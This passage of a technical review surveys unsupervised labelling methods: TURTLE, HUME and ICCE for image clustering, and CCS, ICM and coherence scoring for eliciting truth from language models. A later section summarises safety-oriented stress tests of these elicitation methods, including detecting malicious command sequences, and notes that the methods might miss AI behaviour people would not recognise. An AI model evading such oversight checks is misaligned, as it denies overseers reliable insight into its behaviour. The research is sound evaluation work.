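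A linear classifier trained on human labels reached 91.3% on Cars using DINOv2 embeddings, so the human labelling was close to separable, but the search returned a different one. Cars also differ in colour, body type and the angle of the photograph, and any of these may give wider margins than make and model. There was a similar gap on a dataset of aircraft models, where TURTLE scored 25.3% in the same test and the labelled classifier on DINOv2 scored 87.8%.

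### How much the second model contributes

TURTLE can also run on one embedding space, and then looks only for a wide margin. With CLIP embeddings alone, its average accuracy on the 26 datasets was within one percentage point of that of CLIP's zero-shot classifier for six of eight CLIP models. With ViT-L/14, it was more accurate than the zero-shot classifier on 13 of the 26 datasets. So even without comparing models, TURTLE does roughly as well as a classifier that is given the class names.

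Adding DINOv2 to ViT-L/14 raised accuracy by 31 percentage points on MNIST and 21 on CIFAR-100. These gains could come from agreement between the two models, or from DINOv2 being a better model for those pictures. To tell which, we need to know how well DINOv2 does alone.

Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, give those figures for TURTLE and for their own method, ICCE. They left CLIP out deliberately, because they regard its captions as a form of supervision. ICCE works in three stages:

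1. Train 50 classifiers on DINOv2's embeddings. Each one learns to give a picture the same class as a randomly chosen neighbour. Earlier methods used a fixed number of neighbours, but ICCE takes every neighbour within a set distance, with a minimum number for pictures in sparse regions.
2. Combine the 50 labellings into one. Each classifier numbers its classes differently, so they can't simply vote. ICCE looks for the labelling that shares the most information with all 50.
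3. Train a final classifier on the combined labels.

The flexible choice of neighbours made the biggest difference in the first stage. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the average number of neighbours from 50 to about 941 and accuracy from 81.9% to 91.0%.

The next table gives accuracy for the three datasets where we can compare all the approaches. The last column shows how well the human labelling can be learned from DINOv2 when the labels are available.

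| Dataset | TURTLE, DINOv2 alone | ICCE, DINOv2 alone | TURTLE, CLIP and DINOv2 | CLIP with class names | Linear classifier with labels, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.1% | 88.1% | 89.1% | 78.2% | 93.9% |
| Food101 | 78.9% | 81.6% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet | 69.1% | 70.4% | 72.4% | 75.5% | 86.2% |

DINOv2 alone accounts for nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-100, where adding CLIP brought only two more points. Adding CLIP brought about three points on ImageNet and 14 on Food101, but CLIP is especially good at recognising food, which may explain most of the Food101 gain. The same may be true of STL-10, where TURTLE scored only 72.3% with DINOv2 alone and 99.7% with a CLIP model added, but even fairly small CLIP models had scored over 96% on their own.

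Adding a second model can also lower accuracy. TURTLE scored 69.1% on ImageNet with DINOv2 alone, but 66.3% with DINOv2 and CLIP's smallest model, probably because the weaker CLIP model represented many of ImageNet's classes poorly. The results on language models' errors, by contrast, suggested that a weaker model with different training could be a useful check.

Adding DINOv2 to CLIP made TURTLE worse on several tasks that depend on more than appearance, such as judging the sentiment of a film review from a picture of its text, recognising traffic signs, and guessing the country where someone took a photograph. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's embeddings are a poor fit for these tasks. Linear classifiers trained on human labels also did much worse on them with DINOv2 than with CLIP. A search for labellings that are separable in both embedding spaces tends to miss these categories,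 even though people can easily recognise them.

The quality of the embeddings predicts most of the variation in the results. With CLIP alone, TURTLE's accuracy on the 26 datasets correlated at 0.87 with that of a linear classifier trained on the human labels, and with CLIP and DINOv2 the correlation was 0.88. When Gadetsky and colleagues tried pairs of seven models on ImageNet, the correlation with the models' supervised accuracy was 0.74. TURTLE came within three percentage points of the supervised classifier on five datasets. One of these is Hateful Memes, a two-class dataset on which even a linear classifier trained with labels on DINOv2 scored only 52.4%.

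An independent comparison also gives little evidence that agreement is the main cause. Portella, Santos and Almeida (2026), in *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning*, ran k-means, HUME and TURTLE on eight datasets. Their main embeddings combined each picture's CLIP embedding with CLIP's embeddings of the class names. Only HUME also used DINOv2, as its second model.

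| Method | Average accuracy on eight datasets | Datasets with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 68.5% | 2 |
| HUME | 67.0% | 1 |
| TURTLE | 72.9% | 5 |

HUME, the only method that compared two models, came last on average, though it won on CIFAR-10 with 96.7%. Portella and colleagues ran it for 200 rounds instead of 1,000 because they found its accuracy had stabilised by then, but a longer search might have helped on the harder datasets. TURTLE's result again shows that a wide margin in one set of embeddings can be enough.

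So the evidence that agreement between models helps is modest. A second strong model usually helps a little, and helps a lot where the first model is weak. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would have to compare pairs of models that are equally good but differ in how similar their training was.

### What people supply before the search starts

TURTLE and HUME need no labels, but they do need the number of classes. Gadetsky and colleagues tested how much this number matters on four subsets of ImageNet that have both broad and narrow human labels. They ran TURTLE twice on the same images, once with the number of broad classes and once with the number of narrow classes.

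| Dataset | Broad classes | Accuracy | Narrow classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 13 | 73.1% | 260 | 85.5% |
| ENTITY-30 | 30 | 79.5% | 240 | 82.4% |
| LIVING-17 | 17 | 96.0% | 68 | 87.0% |
| NONLIVING-26 | 26 | 76.9% | 104 | 78.9% |

The search found either of two human labellings fairly well, depending on the number of classes it was given. This is useful, but it means that the number carries information about what people want. In ordinary use, nobody may know the right number, and a curved concept such as colour may not have one, because its shades blend into each other.

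The entropy terms add the assumption that classes are about the same size. Gadetsky and colleagues found that TURTLE was not sensitive to the strength of these terms on 21 balanced datasets. On five unbalanced ones, choosing the strength carefully improved the results, but this may be difficult without labels.

Human categories can also enter through the pretrained models. BiT, one of the models in the HUME experiments, learned from ImageNet-21k, whose images people sorted into classes. Four of the seven models in the TURTLE experiments learned from captions or hashtags that people wrote. The other three were DINOv2 and two models that learned without labels from ImageNet's photographs, the same dataset that TURTLE then sorted.

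Labels in pretraining don't seem to be essential for HUME. It scored 88.4% on CIFAR-10 with DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels, and 85.9% with BiT, which was pretrained with them. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100-20, at 55.5% against 47.8%. The models also differ in size and many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human labels.

*Position* (Lao, 2026) argues that a model trained without labels still receives a form of human supervision, because people chose the pictures it learns from. When an object is in the middle of a photograph, a photographer chose to put it there and someone else chose to include the photograph in a dataset. Lao searched the web for "cup" and found that many of the top pictures showed the handle on the right. Models trained on such pictures learn these patterns. DINO-family models did better on ImageNet as their training data grew,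 as long as the data was mainly pictures of single objects, but they got worse when the data became more general.

Oquab and colleagues, for example, assembled DINOv2's training images by searching a much larger web collection for pictures that resembled those in existing curated datasets, including ImageNet. This made the training images more likely to show the kinds of things that ImageNet's makers had chosen to include, even though DINOv2 was not given the names of ImageNet's classes.

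Lao also warns that researchers may credit a method with discovering categories that it inherited from its pretrained model. Among 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from one leading computer vision conference, the share that relied on outside pretrained models rose steadily between 2020 and 2025. Most of those models came from a few families, including DINO and CLIP. When many methods depend on the same few models, their results may be similar because of choices made in building those models. Lao writes about the field as a whole and does not assess HUME or TURTLE, but both rely on pretrained models of this kind.

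Some useful assumptions come from sources other than people. Lao notes that a model can also learn from geometry, motion or the way a scene changes over time. If two models agreed on a grouping because of what they had learned from such sources, their agreement would be better evidence that the grouping exists independently of human habits.

Where the categories came from matters for the claim that human labellings are invariant to the model, though not for someone who only wants to label a dataset. TURTLE's success shows that many human categories are easy to recover from models trained on pictures that people took and selected. It can't show that the same categories would be easy to recover from models trained on other data.

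### Categories that do not follow appearance

ICCE scored 99.2% on CIFAR-10 but 74.2% on CIFAR-100-20, where HUME had also performed poorly. One of the twenty groups in CIFAR-100-20 is "outdoor scenes", which includes clouds, forests, mountains and seas. People see a connection between these, but the photographs look very different, which makes the group hard to find by searching visual embeddings.

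Baydar and Akbas measured how much this matters by supplying ICCE's first stage with neighbours that shared a human class. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 97.1% on CIFAR-100-20 and from 71.5% to 81.2% on ImageNet. DINOv2's embeddings can therefore be separated into the twenty groups, as they could be into makes of car, but the distances between embeddings don't reveal those groups. A second model whose distances reflect appearance in a similar way would be unlikely to help.

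The combination stage raised the accuracy of a weak version of ICCE on the 100-class subset from 79.4% to 88.3%, but left the strongest version at 93.2%. Baydar and Akbas attribute this to the better classifiers making less varied mistakes. Correlated errors cause the same problem when agreement between models is used in place of labels.

### Other recent clustering methods

Some newer methods collect candidate nouns or generate captions for the pictures, then use this text to guide the grouping. *VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng et al., 2026) compares 17 clustering methods, including eight that use language. It runs them all under the same conditions because earlier papers had often compared results obtained with different models and data. The comparison uses embeddings from a small CLIP model and does not include TURTLE.

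On 12 of 15 datasets, the best method with language had a higher accuracy than the best method without it. The gap was largest on ImageNet-Dogs, a set of photographs of dog breeds, at 82.4% against 67.2%. The advantage of using language was less consistent on large datasets and on those with many similar classes. MAGIC, the best method on ImageNet-Dogs, reached only 44.8% on a dataset of textures, below the 50.9% of k-means. Without labels, a user would have no direct way to tell whether MAGIC had done well or badly on their dataset.

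The choice of embeddings mattered at least as much as the choice of method. The best accuracy on CIFAR-100 in this comparison was 68.0%, about 20 percentage points below what ICCE achieved with the much stronger DINOv2 embeddings. *CLUBench* (2026), a broader comparison, similarly found that k-means on good pretrained embeddings often matched or beat specialised methods. It also notes that the popular tests ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-Dogs overlap in content with the models' pretraining data.

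*Converge to Surprise* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses no pretrained models and does not specify the number of classes. It compares two views of the same picture, as de Sa did with sound and lip movements. One view keeps the pixels on the white squares of a chessboard pattern, and the other keeps those on the black squares. A single network assigns each view to a cluster.

If the pixels were independent random noise, the two views of a picture would fall in the same cluster only by chance. For a cluster that receives a share p of all the views, this would happen for a share q = p² of the pictures. The method measures the actual share, a, and calculates how surprising it is:

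D = a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − q))

The total score is the sum of D over all clusters with more matches than expected. If the network puts everything in one cluster, p, q and a are all 1 and the score is zero, so the method needs no entropy term to prevent this. If the two views always match, two equal clusters score 0.29 and ten equal clusters score 1.44. Finer groupings therefore score higher as long as the two views still agree, which lets the search determine the number of clusters.

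The score depends on which cluster each view falls into, so it changes in jumps and is hard to improve with gradient descent. Zhang and Liu use an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network and moves towards the ones that raise the score. They also periodically train the network by gradient descent on the clusters it has already found.

On three sets of small grey-scale images, two of handwritten digits and one of clothing, they report the highest accuracy among methods that aren't given the number of classes. These datasets are much easier than ImageNet. The method also can't distinguish a meaningful pattern from any other non-random one. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so the two views share the thickness and slant of a digit as well as its identity.

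### Labels for later training

Labels that are mostly right can still be useful for training. Gadetsky and Brbić kept a picture only if most HUME runs put it in the same class and most neighbouring pictures were in that class too. On CIFAR-10, 99.7% of the 400 most reliable pictures in each class had the right label. They then used a few of these pictures to train FreeMatch, a method that learns from a small number of labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. With one labelled example per class, FreeMatch reached 91.2% accuracy using these pictures with HUME's labels, and 83.3% using randomly chosen pictures with correct labels.

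The HUME examples did better because they were typical of their class, whereas a random picture may be unusual. The advantage had disappeared at 25 examples per class, where the correct labels gave 95.1% and HUME's gave 93.3%. On CIFAR-100-20, even the most reliable picture in each class had the right label only 72.7% of the time, and the figure fell to 48.9% with 100 pictures per class. Choosing pictures by agreement between runs works poorly when the runs agree on the wrong grouping.

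Portella and colleagues used TURTLE's labellings to decide which pictures a person should label. Their system adapts CLIP to a new dataset by adjusting the text that describes each class, which requires a few labelled pictures. They grouped the pictures with TURTLE, chose the one in each group that TURTLE assigned with the most confidence, and asked for its label. The earlier version of the system grouped the pictures with k-means and chose the one nearest the centre of each group.

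After one round of labelling, the average accuracy was 65.9% with TURTLE and 63.4% with k-means. After eight rounds, the TURTLE version was more accurate on six of the eight datasets, including STL-10 (96.4% against 95.1%). On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the k-means version was more accurate (88.1% against 86.0%), even though TURTLE's groups had matched the breeds better at the start.

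## Labels that are consistent within one language model

HUME and TURTLE look for labellings that linear classifiers can learn from each embedding space. Other methods use a single language model and look for labels that are consistent with each other. For example, if a labelling marks "cats are mammals" as true, it should mark "cats are not mammals" as false. Like HUME and TURTLE, these methods need no human labels. But the labels and the check on them come from the same model, so these methods can't expose that model's quirks as a second model might.

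Researchers developed methods for finding consistent labels mainly to learn which statements a model represents internally as true. The model's answers are an imperfect guide because a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. People can't always supply correct labels either, especially for hard questions.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for a direction in a language model's embedding space that separates true answers from false ones:

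1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Compute the model's embedding of each text. Subtract the average "Yes" embedding from all the "Yes" embeddings, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the largest difference between the two texts would be the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each embedding into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
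4. Answer each question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and choose "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The training in step 3 uses no labels. It minimises this quantity, averaged over the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards it for making one of the probabilities small. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which side of the boundary means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two accuracies.

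CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly and balancing their answers gave 67.2%, and a linear classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

They argued that the method works because truth is consistent in this way and few other features in a language model are.

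### Any labelling can meet the condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that labels unrelated to truth can also satisfy the condition. Suppose we label each question 1 if it has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that sets p⁺ to this label and p⁻ to 1 minus the label has zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The same construction works for any way of labelling the questions 0 or 1.

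A linear probe can't compute most of these labellings, so CCS won't necessarily return a meaningless one. But the proof shows that the loss gives no reason to expect labels that track truth. The result depends on which labelling the probe learns most easily from the embeddings.

The two texts in a pair resemble the two views in co-training, but they lack the independence that the co-training bound requires. They contain the same question and pass through the same model, so anything in the question can create a dependence between them.

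Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. The probes differed only in their random starting parameters.

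Another version of the prompt described a character, Alice, who was an expert on reviews, and added at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the text, without learning anything about opinions.

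That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which the task was to identify a text's topic and the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. In the examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means were mostly accurate on companies as well as on other topics.

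These results seem to conflict with the robustness that Burns and colleagues found, but their misleading examples were probably a weaker distraction, since the examples had little effect on most models' direct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Since PCA ignores the consistency condition, the condition probably contributes little to CCS's results. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency checks to have the same problem, because a language model can represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. In a talk on this work, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Varma (2024) raised the possibility of looking for differences between how a model represents truth and how it represents other features.

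### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement. In Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

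Here D is the set of labelled items, xᵢ is an item, such as a maths problem with a proposed solution, and yᵢ is its label, "True" or "False". For each item, the method puts all the other labelled items in the model's prompt and records the probability that the model assigns to yᵢ. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled "True". α sets the balance between the probabilities and the contradiction count, and usually starts at 50.

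Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two claims and their reverses. The first claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the second is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. The contradiction rule allows only one of each claim and its reverse to be true. Labelling honesty and correct code as the more harmless options scores well because each label makes the other more likely. Labelling lying and cheating as more harmless is also consistent, but the model gives those labels a lower probability because of how people use the word "harmless". ICM can therefore usually tell which class is which, unlike CCS.

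Without the contradiction rule, the search could give every item the same label, since each label would then be easy to predict from the rest. This nearly always happened in one of the three main tests and rarely in another.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Choose eight items and label them at random.
2. Pick another item, which may already have a label. Favour unlabelled items that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
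3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable, given the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If the score falls by an amount Δ, accept the change with probability e^(−Δ/T). Then return to step 2.

T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted in the first round and a 2% chance in the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck. The search can also correct earlier labels, and it still worked fairly well when all eight starting labels were wrong.

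HUME also judges a labelling by how well some labels predict others, but it does so in a second model's embedding space.

### How accurate the labels were

In the three main tests, pretrained Llama 3 models judged whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were correct (TruthfulQA), whether solutions to school maths problems were correct (GSM8K), and which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The ICM column gives the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels.

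| Test | Asking the model directly | CCS | ICM | Learning from human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM did nearly as well as the benchmark labels on the first two tests and better than human labels on Alpaca. The human labels for Alpaca were noisy because each came from one person, while each test answer came from a majority vote of four people.

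In a fourth test, the model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was more likely to be by the man. ICM reached 80% accuracy, about the same as learning from the correct labels. Five people hired for the task reached 60%. People know the category "author's gender" well, but they can't reliably apply it to this kind of text. Someone checking ICM's labels by reading the posts would therefore have trouble recognising what the labels meant.

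Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random. Models that learned from ICM's labels did better. ICM's errors therefore seem to fit a pattern that the model can follow, and a coherence check can't detect errors of that kind.

A version of ICM for larger datasets was used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and coding.

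### How much of the method matters

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, looked for the parts of ICM that produced these results. Putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt alone closed 53–93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. They suggest that examples make the task and its format clearer to the model even when the labels are wrong.

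They then tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the labelled examples for the next. Combined with a contradiction rule, bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap. This method never calculates ICM's score, but using earlier labels to predict new ones may raise that score indirectly.

The TruthfulQA result is probably too high. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the contradiction rule for that test used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London and Rome. The rule required these answers to have the same label, so if the model could tell that one was wrong, it also got the others right.

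Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 items. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search. The model already reached about 75% on the blog posts when asked directly, and about 78% when given correctly labelled examples, so the search may contribute little to the model's advantage over people on this task.

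Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 items improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points with correct labels, but mostly did not help the simple unsupervised methods. The model probably learns something new from larger sets of correct labels, while these methods can only bring out what it has already learned. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM with the larger training set.

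### What a coherence score measures

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

χ = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

The negative of this quantity is the number of bits needed to write down the answers using a code based on the model's probabilities. A coherent set of answers is therefore one that the model can compress well.

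Their example has two questions, about which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, have a probability of 0.175 each. Taken separately, mustard is more probable than mayonnaise for burgers, and ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise for fries (0.35 against 0.3 in both cases). But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a score of −1.74 against −2.51 for each of the other combinations.

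ICM's measure instead predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. In the example, mayonnaise on one food guarantees mayonnaise on the other, so that pair gets the highest possible score, zero. Mustard and ketchup predict each other half the time and score −2. The ranking is the same as before.

Suppose that only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both and the other four combinations were equally common. The coherence of the mayonnaise pair would fall to −6.6, compared with −2.0 for mustard and ketchup. ICM's measure would still be zero for mayonnaise and −2 for the other pair. ICM can therefore favour an unlikely set of answers because each answer makes the others likely, which helps to explain why it needs a contradiction rule. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have similarly worried about circularity when beliefs justify one another.

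According to the theory, the supervision comes from pretraining, which teaches the model which sets of answers are likely, and the search uses this knowledge. Qiu and colleagues consider a learner that has some correct labels and many unlabelled questions, and that prefers more compressible sets of answers. They prove that a lower bound on its worst-case accuracy is highest when compressibility is measured with probabilities from the best available approximation to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the natural choice for this approximation.

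The theorem does not show that coherence works better than other methods in typical cases, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The definition of coherence also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of language models.

Qiu and colleagues tested a search for coherent answers on school maths problems, using a model with one billion parameters. The model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires the correct answers. In earlier trials, some runs had settled on a narrow set of answers, and they suspect that these answers were highly coherent but less accurate.

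### Salience

Wen and colleagues designed one task that they expected ICM to fail. They had a model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and labelled that poem as better. In the prompt, they asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

People can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun, and a language model surely can too, but nothing in the prompt or in ordinary writing about poetry suggests that mentioning the sun makes a poem better. Wen and colleagues describe such a concept as not "salient" to the model. Salience is how prominent a concept is when the model processes particular items with a particular prompt. A search of this kind tends to return the most salient concept that meets its conditions, which may not be the one a person had in mind.

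Model A had the same problem with the twelve pictures, because the background was more prominent than the animal. We could measure prominence there by the margin, but in the studies of language models, researchers mostly infer salience from which concept the methods found. So unless someone measures salience separately, "the search finds the most salient concept" is more of a description than a prediction.

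The prompt can change what is salient to the model. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to produce examples that match the values of a chosen group of people. One model can thus support several coherent sets of labels, and coherence alone can't identify the set a user wants.

### Tests with distractions, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

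In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because, in most of them, no feature is more salient than truth, the classes are balanced, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these properties and tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting Llama 3.1 models. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM, which takes much more compute, because an earlier comparison had found the two similarly accurate.

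Another experiment tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a linear probe on labelled examples of an easy task and then applying it to a harder one. The easy task was comparing the sizes of numbers.

The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. The researchers added a salient distracting feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. When the feature was a statement that a professor agreed with that solution's answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense changed it by less than 2.

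Another dataset, LIAR, contains political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked which comments in a set of online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Political leaning and toxicity are familiar categories, so a person inspecting these labels might find them meaningful without noticing that they answered a different question.

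*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a remedy for such distractions. It sorts the pairs of texts into clusters and subtracts each cluster's averages separately, which should remove a distracting feature the way CCS removes the last word. Canavan and colleagues tried this with CCS and PCA on the professor's opinions, and it made no appreciable difference.

**Unbalanced data.** CCS subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" embeddings. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction should remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word. CCS and PCA did get worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, when all the solutions were incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data, or better.

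A more realistic dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. The score was the probability that a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would give 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. Because easy-to-hard generalisation did not train on these sequences, it scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but it scored only 0.67 with the smaller one.

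**Unanswerable questions.** The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores on the maths problems and Var(X) is the variance when half the scores come from maths and half from opinions. It is near 100% if the opinions all get middling scores, and 50% if the method scores both kinds of item in the same way.

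No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. According to the researchers' own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), this was because some methods learned to separate maths from politics, and bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

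### Combining several predictors

If a search returns the wrong concept, another predictor from the same model might still have found the right one. Canavan and colleagues tested this idea by combining 128 or 256 linear probes, which were either random directions or the leading components from PCA. They tried two ways of weighting them:

- **By consensus.** Add the probes one at a time. Give a probe a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current combination on more than half the items, and −1 if it doesn't.
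- **By an easy task.** Give more weight to the probes that do well on the labelled comparisons of numbers.

They also trained a single probe on a mixture of the CCS loss and the labelled easy task.

Only combinations of PCA components avoided following political leaning on LIAR. They still followed toxicity on the online comments, and no combination did well on all the tests. Consensus weighting can reverse a probe's answers with a weight of −1 but cannot remove the probe, so if many probes respond to the distraction, the combination will follow it too.

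All the probes in a combination also used the same model's embeddings, so their errors were likely to be correlated. Adding a second model might help if the distracting feature were less salient in its embeddings, but these tests did not include that comparison.

The results depend on human labels, which would be missing where these methods are meant to be used. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could therefore fail without anyone noticing, for example when searching for illegal AI behaviour that people would not recognise themselves. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and they acknowledge that some of their datasets, such as the mixture of maths and politics, are unrealistic.

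## Features shared by several models

The searches for consistent labels are limited to a single language model. Other researchers compare individual features across several models, and many of them expect to find universality, meaning that models with different architectures and training learn the same features.

Universality differs from the invariance that Gadetsky and Brbić look for. A labelling gives every item in a dataset a class, whereas a feature can be zero on most items. A feature for railway tracks, used as a two-class labelling, would put almost every photograph in the same class, and the entropy terms in HUME and TURTLE discourage such uneven splits. A labelling can also be invariant without matching any single feature, because a linear classifier can combine many features.

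### Matching features after training

In an early example from 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched for Rosetta Neurons, individual units in separately trained image models that respond to the same regions of the same pictures. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), they found units for similar visual concepts in models with different architectures, tasks and training data. The models weren't trained to match, so the matches can't be a product of the search method's own training. But Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) object in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* that such searches take too much computation for many models and can't translate one model's features into another's.

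Researchers can also train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and pair up the features. The result then depends heavily on what counts as a match. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared two small language models, Mamba and Pythia, on ten million words and word fragments (tokens) from Wikipedia. Mamba compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size, whereas Pythia can look back at every earlier token. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they found the Pythia feature with the largest overlap:

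J = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

Nagaraj and colleagues counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its overlap J with a Pythia feature was above 0.35, and 99.98% of the Mamba features passed. The largest overlap for any feature was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, an overlap of 0.41 means that each is active without the other on about 42% of its tokens. They took the threshold from the range of overlaps they had observed, and they had no estimate of the overlap to expect by chance. They also compared each Mamba feature with 32,768 Pythia features, which raises the best overlap even among unrelated features. Nagaraj and colleagues recommend that later studies measure the overlap of randomly paired features. Without that measurement, the 99.98% figure is weak evidence of universality.

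### Training one dictionary for several models

Thasarathan and colleagues avoid matching by training a single sparse autoencoder on several models at once. They used the final-layer embeddings of three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP, which learned from captioned images much as CLIP did, and a vision transformer (ViT) that learned from ImageNet's labels. Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary of 6,144 directions. The features have the same numbering in all three, so feature 50 should stand for the same thing in each model. Training on ImageNet photographs repeats these steps:

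1. Pick one of the three models at random.
2. Use that model's encoder to turn its embeddings of a batch of photographs into scores, and keep only the highest few scores for each patch of a photograph.
3. Multiply the scores by each model's dictionary to reconstruct all three models' embeddings of the same photographs.
4. Add up the three reconstruction errors and adjust the chosen model's encoder and dictionary to reduce the total.

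If model i supplies the scores, the total error is

L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Zᵢ Dⱼ‖

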